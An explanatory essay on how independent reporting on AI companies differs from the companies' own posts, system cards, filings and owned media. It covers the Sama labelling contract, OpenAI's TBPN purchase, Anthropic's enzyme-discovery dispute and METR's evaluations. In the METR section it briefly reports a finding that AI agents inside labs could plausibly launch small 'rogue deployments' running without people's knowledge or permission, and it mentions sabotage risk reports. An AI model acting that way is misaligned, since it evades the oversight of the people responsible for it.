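# Independent investigative reporting on AI companies, and how it differs from what the companies say about themselves

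## What makes reporting on an AI company independent

AI companies, also called labs, develop advanced AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Much of what the public knows about these companies comes from their own announcements, research papers, interviews and the safety documents they issue with new models. A smaller part comes from reporters whom the companies neither pay nor direct.

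People inside an AI company know which texts and images a model was trained on, how it behaved in tests before its release, what has gone wrong since, and which colleagues objected. Outsiders tend to learn such things late and indirectly, for example through lawsuits and resignations. In *Court Filing Shows OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make "Gazillions"*, Walker (2026) reported private remarks by executives about a product trained on journalists' work, including that "millions of people" could see it as "theft of unprecedented proportions". In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week and warned of risks, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*.

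A company's account of itself is therefore partial, even when every sentence in it is true, because the company decides which questions to answer. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on its software for detecting sexual, hateful and violent text, explains how human annotators label samples of text to train the software. The researchers held regular sessions to settle ambiguous cases. In each category, auditors checked ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten to which the model gave a probability above 50%. In a paragraph on the annotators' welfare, the February 2023 version says that outside vendors choose them for skill and willingness, that counsellors vet them, and that they may opt out at any point. But the paper does not name the vendors or say in which country the annotators worked or what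 they earned.

### Company communications and investigative reporting

Company communications are anything a company writes, commissions, pays for or approves about itself. This includes blog posts, but also sponsored articles and talk shows the company owns.

Investigative reporting is original reporting that establishes facts that someone with power has kept from the public or misdescribed. Dartmouth College's library says the reporter looks for "something that somebody, somewhere, wishes to remain a secret". UNESCO's handbook for investigative reporters also counts matters hidden by accident, "behind a chaotic mass of facts". David Kaplan quotes the handbook in *What Is Investigative Journalism?*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), and excludes quick scoops from leaks or tips, typically from someone in political power, as "leak journalism". An investigation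 needs a hypothesis, primary sources to test it against and thorough fact-checking, which take longer than a day or two.

### Four tests

How far a piece of writing is independent of the company it describes depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Who pays for it?
2. Who chooses the subject?
3. Who may see or change the text before publication?
4. Who can stop it?

Here is how five common cases usually come out.

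| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the subject | Who may see or change the text | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company blog post | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Embargoed launch story | The newsroom | Largely the company | The newsroom | The newsroom |
| Contracted evaluation | Often the company | Company and evaluator together | The evaluator, and often the company | Depends on the contract |
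| Foundation-funded article | The foundation, in part or whole | The reporter, within the funder's theme | The newsroom | The newsroom |
| Investigation from leaked documents | The newsroom | The reporter, within what the source leaked | The newsroom; the company hears the findings | The newsroom, or a court |

Under an embargo, a company gives a reporter information early, and she agrees not to publish it before a set time. Her newsroom pays her and she writes what she likes, so in those respects her story about a launch looks as independent as any other. But the company has chosen the subject, the publication time and the material, and it can leave her out next time.

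Contracted evaluations are the hardest case to classify. An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its practices, usually by agreement with the company, but is not owned by it. The terms vary between agreements, and companies were still negotiating them in autumn 2026. According to Reuters reporting summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish until at least 5 October, because they feared losing trade secrets. Reuters cited two people who knew about the talks. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that reviewers should be free to publish their main findings without edits by the company.

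Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that reviewers it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. When a firm is new to its models, Anthropic reserves the power to check and approve what the firm writes during that early period. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually removes confidential details and that reviewers are free to disclose that the cuts were large. Removing a trade secret leaves a report's conclusions intact, but the power to approve a report is in effect the power to block it. Even if an evaluator who needs such approval is expert and honest, the public cannot tell whether a missing report means that the evaluator found nothing or that the company withheld consent.

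When a foundation funds an article, the concern is that the funder, rather than the company, could influence it. Many newsrooms address this with an editorial firewall, a rule that funders have no say in what reporters cover or how. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, backed Varsha Bansal's investigation of the facial recognition software that Uber used to lock drivers in India out of their accounts. Uber did not help pay for it. Even with a firewall, though, a funder still influences coverage by choosing which proposals get money, and therefore which stories exist.

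An investigation based on leaked documents does best on the four tests, though not perfectly. The leaker has chosen what to leak and may have a grudge. The right of reply, the practice of putting findings to their subject before publication and printing the answer, gives the company a chance to object, but also to make threats. GIJN's *Holding the Power of Big Tech Accountable*, which reports discussions among about a hundred journalists who met in November 2025, lists litigation threats, non-disclosure agreements (contracts that forbid someone to reveal specified information) and pressure on sources as common obstacles.

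So independence comes in degrees, and some of the four tests matter more than others. The power to stop publication matters more than funding, because someone who can block a text can demand changes before allowing it to be published. A funder who has really given up the other three powers has little left to bargain with.

A high score doesn't make a reporter neutral, either. Participants at the same meeting urged journalists to put power at the centre of AI coverage and to challenge what they saw as the industry's favourite stories, such as that AI is inevitable or objective. There are good arguments for that agenda, but it steers reporters towards some facts and away from others, much as a company's interests shape what it publishes on its blog. Reporters and companies seldom leave out the same facts, so someone who reads both accounts learns more than someone who reads only one.

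### The workers who labelled text for OpenAI

On 18 January 2023, Time magazine published the vendor, country and wage that are missing from OpenAI's paper, which was first posted in August 2022. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, identified the vendor as Sama, a San Francisco firm that employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. OpenAI did not disclose the names of its outsourcers.

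In February 2022, Billy Perrigo published an investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, for which moderators in Nairobi watched videos of executions and child abuse. He later learned that OpenAI had also been a Sama client, he explained in *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*. He was still reporting on OpenAI's work with Sama when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

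He read hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods. According to the documents, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages of text in November 2021, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. Three contracts worth about $200,000 in total covered the work. Around three dozen people did it in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

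OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, received a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), a bonus of around $70 because of the explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. That came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 for someone who exceeded every target. Only the senior staff who checked the others' labels could take home $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

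Perrigo had to learn what the work was like from four people who did it. Three of them told him that managers expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, each from about 100 words to well over 1,000 words long. All four described lasting mental harm. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They could in principle see counsellors, but all four said the sessions were rare and unhelpful, which they blamed on the pressure to produce.

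Both companies replied, and Time printed the replies:

- Sama's spokesperson put the workload at 70 passages a shift and the pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs earned the higher sums. The $12.50, the spokesperson added, also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and staff could see licensed therapists individually as well as in groups.
- OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that Sama's workers in Kenya had contributed to a detector that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. The company had set no productivity targets, the spokesperson said, and Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

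Time's story holds up rather well against these answers on pay. Sama's lowest figure is 14 cents above Time's and still below the receptionist's minimum, so the two mainly disagree about the top of the range. CBS News later reported that *60 Minutes* had reviewed documents with the same rate of $12.50. The evidence on workload is weaker. Three anonymous workers gave one account and a spokesperson gave another, and the four people who chose to talk, out of some three dozen, may not have been typical.

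Outside researchers did find problems at Sama more generally. Fairwork (2023), a research project that rates working conditions, first recorded unpaid overtime, short contracts, dangerous levels of job strain and a "culture of fear". It then recorded about 24 changes that Sama made in response, including a guaranteed living wage. In a rebuttal from the month of the Facebook story, Sama (2022) had said that it paid content moderators twice the living wage. The two statements can both be true, since the guarantee concerned Sama's workers in general, but they leave rather different impressions.

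Accounts differ on why the contracts ended. In February 2022 Sama began a separate job for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama said it cancelled everything because OpenAI had added the illegal categories after work began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, so it could not confirm what they showed. The four employees had heard from their managers that the reason was bad publicity from Time's Facebook story of 14 February. Three days after that story, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work, but her message does not make the motive clear. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their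 jobs. Some had told Sama they needed the work to support their families.

By the four tests, Time's investigation is about as independent of OpenAI as journalism gets, but a much worse article would also have passed them. Quartz, another outlet with no evident reason to please OpenAI, retold Time's findings and put the number of workers at 200, where Time had reported around three dozen. The larger number probably came from a different part of Time's article, about some 200 jobs that Sama was cutting in Nairobi as it gave up moderating for Facebook. Quartz also said the labellers watched videos, although the contracts were for text. It reported that Sama had closed its Nairobi office for good, yet a few lines later mentioned that the firm had advised dismissed staff to apply for other jobs in East Africa. Independence removes one motive for getting things wrong, but it doesn't prevent mistakes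 made in haste.

### Dates, 2020 to 2026

Karen Hao profiled OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. Perrigo published two investigations of Sama, in February 2022 and January 2023. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* published interviews with 36 current and former freelancers for the data firm Scale AI, whose workers in the Philippines often earned less than the minimum wage. Vox investigated OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, and Reuters ran a series on Meta in 2025. In March 2026 the technology site 404 Media published *AI Is African Intelligence*, in which Koebler (2026) reported that Kenyan data workers were still underpaid. The *New Yorker* investigated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the same year, and in October Reuters described the bargaining over what evaluators may publish. Sama announced more than 1,100 layoffs in April 2026 after losing its contract with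 Meta, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. In November Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the firm was closing down, based on a letter to creditors.

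## What AI companies publish about themselves

A company blog post does as badly as possible on all four tests, but it may contain facts that no reporter could obtain alone, because only the company can test a model before its release or examine what happens inside it. Companies publish in several forms, which differ in how much they reveal and in the consequences of making a false statement.

### Posts, papers and safety documents

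Launch posts are the most common form of company publication. Staff write them to announce a model, a product or a result, and the company decides what to include. *Claude accelerates protein design*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes two experiments with its Claude models. In one, Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen molecule, for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. In the other, Claude Opus 5 analysed a contract laboratory's raw files on the identity and purity of chemical compounds. It took 23 and 19 minutes, and its purity figure was within 0.1 percentage points of the laboratory's.

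*Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, an article in The Next Web, notes that two outside laboratories tested the binders but Anthropic reported the results itself. Outside testing makes wrong measurements less likely, but it doesn't tell readers whether other experiments went less well, and companies aren't obliged to publish those. If a launch post misleads customers, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat it as deceptive marketing. But vague praise is hard to prove false, so the company is more likely to face embarrassment than action by the commission.

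A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, abilities and known risks. The company's researchers write most of it, sometimes with outside partners. For Claude Mythos Preview, a gene therapy company called Dyno supplied a test of biological skill, according to *Dyno Therapeutics*, a web page about the partnership. The model had to use a few measurements to work out how a biological sequence affects function, predict the function of other sequences and then design better ones. Dyno used unpublished sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The model's results could be compared with those of 57 people with expertise in machine learning and biology who had taken the same test since 2018. Few outsiders could have set up such a comparison before the model's release. But the company chooses which tests to report, and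 it need not describe the training data or earlier versions of the model that behaved worse.

A risk report sets out a company's argument about how dangerous its models are overall and whether its safeguards are good enough. It can cover models that only the company's staff use and that outsiders may not know exist. Employees write these reports and the company can black out passages, although outside evaluators review some of them.

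For a long time, a false statement in a safety document carried little legal risk unless it misled customers or investors. In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. It covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't apply to an overly favorable account of how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

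Research papers usually give the most detail. Named researchers write them and stake their reputations on them, but their employer can decide whether a paper appears. One example is *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, the technical report behind Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a new enzyme system. It traces part of what Claude did to signals inside a model called Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, which nobody without access to the model's inner workings could have found. All six authors work at Anthropic, and the report had not gone through peer review, a journal's check by independent scientists. A journal can retract a paper with false results, but a paper that a company posts on its own site isn't subject to even that check.

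In essays and interviews, executives describe what they intend, or at least what they want others to think they intend. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could greatly speed up biology, and Anthropic linked to the essay when it announced the enzyme system. Executives choose which questions their essays answer. Interviewers can ask other questions, but the company often decides who speaks and when. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) drew on "exclusive interviews" with an Anthropic manager and a partner at the Allen Institute. Here "exclusive" meant that Fortune got the announcement first, not that it had found out something the partners wanted to hide. An executive who gives a false answer in an interview mostly risks losing credibility, unless investors relied on the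 answer.

### Why a securities filing carries more liability

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Anthropic filed one in 2026. Executives and lawyers draft an S-1 with the banks that will sell the shares, and auditors check the accounts. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors sign it. The company must disclose its finances, main shareholders, important lawsuits and the main risks to its business, much of which it would not otherwise publish. The SEC's staff can ask questions and press for changes, but the agency doesn't vouch for the contents.

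Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement misstated something important to investors or left out something they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless, and they usually don't have to show that they read the filing. They can recover roughly the fall in value from the price they paid, up to the offering price. The company has few defences, mainly that the shares fell for some other reason. Directors and banks are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly and had good grounds for believing the filing, so each has a personal reason to question optimistic claims. Wilfully making a false statement in a registration statement is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

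Blog posts usually come under a weaker rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which broadly bans fraud in buying and selling securities. An investor who sues under it must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that she relied on the statement, and that it caused her loss. Someone who believed the post but bought no shares has no claim under either law.

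Suppose a company says in a blog post and in its S-1 that it has fixed a serious security flaw, but the claim is false because an engineer made an honest mistake. The company would probably correct the blog post, but it could face a costly lawsuit over the S-1 if its share price fell when the truth came out.

However, securities law protects investors rather than the public, so a company can leave out a fact that would hardly affect its share price, such as the pay of a few dozen contractors. Lawyers also tend to list every conceivable risk, which protects the company but makes it hard to tell which risks its executives worry about.

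### Reasons for keeping information back

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. Training methods are trade secrets, and a rival who learns them doesn't have to work them out. A detailed account of a company's security would help someone steal a model. Users' conversations may contain medical details or unpublished research. A full description of how a model helped with a dangerous virus could help someone make one.

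Companies can also use these reasons to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell when they do. California's law offers a sensible compromise. Developers may cut trade secrets and matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the safety documents that the law requires. But they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe and justify the cuts, so readers at least learn that something is missing. Most company communications carry no such notice. OpenAI's paper on its text detector, for example, gave no sign that the company had left out the wages of Kenyan workers. Of the four reasons, only commercial secrecy could plausibly apply to that omission.

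### OpenAI's talk show

Owned media are publications or shows that belong to a company they may have to cover, and they can look much more like journalism than a company blog does. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live talk show that runs for three hours every weekday. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, two former start-up founders, present it. TBPN had 11 employees and about 70,000 viewers an episode, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026), and its guests had included the chief executives of Meta and Microsoft. The companies did not disclose the price, which the Financial Times put in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

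OpenAI (2026) published the message in which Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff about the TBPN deal. Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. She also said TBPN would be part of OpenAI's strategy organisation and report to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer and a former strategist in the Clinton administration. She praised the hosts' "comms and marketing instincts" and looked forward to using their talent "outside of the show" to bring AI to the world.

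The marketing work makes the promise of independence harder to keep. Axios reported in *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* that Coogan told viewers "we don't need to run anything through anyone". That is easy to believe of a live show, but the hosts will find it awkward to question OpenAI hard while helping with its marketing, and they will know what their employer prefers without being told. Coogan also had an older tie to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had invested in his first company.

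The deal also changed who pays for the show. Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that TBPN was to wind down its advertising business. That frees the show from its sponsors, who had included Google's Gemini division, but makes it depend on OpenAI for money. It is unclear how much revenue the show was giving up. Axios and The Next Web both cited the Journal for $5 million of advertising revenue in 2025, but for 2026 Axios gave a target of $15 million and The Next Web a figure above $30 million.

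Critics doubted that TBPN had much independence to protect. In *The AI Sector’s Crass Bid for Media Domination*, Futrelle (2026) described the show's interviews as soft and argued that OpenAI wanted public conversations without journalists in them. He quoted Patrick Redford of the website Defector, who had called the show "indistinguishable from marketing" even before the sale. Futrelle also pointed to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which launched an upbeat technology magazine called Future in 2021 and gave up on it in less than a year and a half. Axios raised the concern that executives of rival companies may not want to appear on a show that OpenAI owns.

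Jonathan Hunt (2026) defended OpenAI's purchase of TBPN in *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing*. Hunt runs the media arm of the software company HubSpot, which bought several newsletters and podcasts and, he wrote, left them editorially independent. He argued that audiences care whether they can trust the presenters, not who pays them, so an owner that turns a trusted show into a mouthpiece destroys the value of what it bought. But he conceded that independence is hard to sustain when a show with an audience as small as TBPN's makes money in the usual ways, through branded content and advertising.

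HubSpot's example is less reassuring than it sounds, because a general business newsletter can go for months without mentioning HubSpot, whereas a daily technology show can't avoid OpenAI. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", but OpenAI owns the show and can close it or replace them, and viewers can't enforce Simo's promise. The best evidence of whether the promise is being kept is the episodes. A fair comparison would count how often the hosts raised lawsuits against OpenAI before and after the sale, and check how they treated its rivals' launches and whether those rivals still came on the show.

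### Two accounts of a CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a pattern resembling CRISPR in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, first attracted attention as an odd pattern of repeats in the DNA of bacteria.

About 950 Claude agents, copies of the model that each work on a task independently, searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They first collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. From these they picked 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). One candidate combined a known enzyme, a partner gene beside it and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named it ART,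 for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Human scientists then found that the repeats appear as distinct short RNA molecules when a virus carrying them infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. That suggests the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is, and nobody has shown that ART can edit genes.

Anthropic has given different accounts of how much of this Claude did. In the announcement, the company wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system and that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) pointed out that the technical report divides the research into two phases. The first ran without human intervention, but in the second, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though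 not entirely". Readers could have corrected the announcement from the company's own papers, but far more people read announcements than technical reports. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the announcement's stronger claim because it offers Claude Science, a product for researchers that Buntz (2026) covered in *Research & Development World*.

None of Anthropic's documents mentioned Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. He appeared four days later in a New York Times story by Carl Zimmer, which The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told the Times that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes since 2022, when he first came across them in jumbo phages, which are viruses with unusually large genomes. "We were aware of these repeats more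 than one year ago," he said. The team had not published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. It also said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a Turkish summary of the Times story, reported both Mestre's concern and Anthropic's denial.

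CNN followed on 8 October with Katie Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre told CNN that he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the enzymes on a private Claude account, and that Anthropic's result "is essentially the same finding." He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more likely that people had contributed more knowledge and direction to the search than Anthropic implied. Recul noted that Anthropic did not answer CNN's email.

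| | Anthropic's announcement and technical report | New York Times and CNN reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The search | Number of agents, the steps they took, signals inside the model | No independent access to the model or its training records |
| Earlier work | Credit to previous studies of the enzyme, nothing on the Copenhagen team | Four years of unpublished work in Copenhagen, some of it shared with Claude |
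| Human role | A prompt and laboratory work in the announcement; more direction in the technical report | Mestre's suspicion that people guided the search more than Anthropic implied |
| Outside opinion | Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, who found the work "genuinely intriguing" | More sceptical biologists, including one who said many in the field knew of such systems |
| Evidence others can check | The technical report | Little beyond Mestre's word until he publishes |

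Other outlets adopted the company's framing to varying degrees. On the day of the announcement, Constantin (2026) put the main uncertainty in the headline, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Two days after the Times story, the summary of Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), in Smithsonian magazine, still called the work a major advancement because AI had done it "mostly on its own".

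Sceptical coverage sometimes exaggerated too. Bot Mutiny wrote that the public had learned of Anthropic's biology laboratory only days before the announcement. Anthropic did confirm the laboratory to TechCrunch on 18 September and would give no details, but a trade outlet had run a story earlier in the year headlined *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big on Drug Discovery* (SynBioBeta, 2026). The story covered a public talk by Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who later co-wrote the technical report.

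Biologists disagree about whether Claude made a discovery. Some said publicly that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that discovery means working out what the system does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed a widely shared post making this argument, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The article's Japanese edition, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, contrasts describing AI as a tool, like a microscope, with describing it as the discoverer, as companies now do. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the change was real, because an agent had taken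 a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. The disagreement is partly about the word "discovery". The transcripts that Yoon and colleagues cite suggest that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly, which is more than following set instructions but far short of knowing what the repeats are for.

In the dispute over who came first, Anthropic's statement that it knew of no published work and Mestre's statement that his team had known of the repeats for over a year can both be true. Mestre's statement conflicts only with Anthropic's further claim that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the pattern. On 11 October, Anthropic posted its report to bioRxiv, a public archive of biology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, which gave it a dated scientific record. Mestre could strengthen his case by releasing dated drafts.

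Nobody has produced evidence that Mestre's conversations influenced Claude, and a more ordinary explanation is that several groups were studying the same enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." But outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial, because it rests on training records that only Anthropic holds. Mestre has stopped using Claude.

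## Work that looks independent but is controlled or paid for by the industry

An outsider with access to Anthropic's training records could check whether the company trained Claude on Mestre's conversations. AI companies show some outsiders private records, usually under a contract that limits what the outsiders can publish. Companies also fund research by other organisations, and political groups with money from AI executives and investors pay for publicity. Sometimes the arrangement is public from the start, so readers can take it into account. In other cases it became public only because a contractor complained or someone read a website's source code.

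### Evaluators under contract

In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over evaluators' reports, although OpenAI and Amodei had recently promised evaluators "editorial independence". Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that the companies worried most about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's and could take what they learn to a rival.

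One of Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion. Company employees might watch embedded evaluators at work, and evaluators might have to stay out of other companies while embedded at one. Neither precaution gives the company a say over the text of a report. But an engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator about a problem while a colleague is listening, and evaluators limited to one company at a time will find it harder to compare several.

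Redactions are harder to settle. Someone who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, a sudden improvement in training methods interests both competitors and safety researchers.

The terms were still changing that month. One source said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters had also seen a contract, already used by some laboratories, that according to Stan's summary lets evaluators publish even confidential details without the company's consent. If the summary is right, a company can give evaluators access without keeping a veto over what they publish.

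Companies can also refuse outside tests, so an evaluator who insists on better terms may get no access at all. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would give the institute access to its new models. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how anyone examines their systems.

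Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. An earlier article in The Next Web, which Stan links to, reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had itself said that evaluation shouldn't work this way. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but consulting firms still want to keep their clients. In a public radio story, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the field's independence and its science.

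### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR says that donations fund its work, and that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company can therefore end METR's access to its models but can't cut off its income. METR also wrote in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

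Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator who has seen both versions can tell the public whether the missing passages matter. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had a reservation about one of them, but thought that disclosing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

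METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Its criticism suggests that Anthropic did not control the text of the review.

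In February and March 2026, METR also examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make it highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

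METR was frank about what it had conceded to get this far. Any company could leave the project silently before approving the release of its private information, so a fifth participant could have dropped out without readers knowing. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". A careful newspaper editor would cut such a claim too, but METR listed these omissions among the effects of needing good relations with the companies. A reader can't tell how much of the caution came from editorial standards rather than from the need to maintain those relations.

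METR's most ambitious work on Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and test scores for unreleased models. They did not ask for or receive the models themselves, as Brinsa noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests.

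Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members also received company hardware and office space, 春夏冬 reported in the Japanese news story *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

METR mainly investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that on well-specified tasks the company was probably progressing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised METR. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmark tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable calculations gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

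METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and used that right to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. The items it had to leave out included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

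Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, who cites an Associated Press story. The reason is serious, since it would be odd to publish instructions for speeding up AI progress if it is already dangerously fast. But outsiders would need the same information to judge whether METR's estimate is right. The five redactions in March took little away from readers, while the ones in November left them dependent on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

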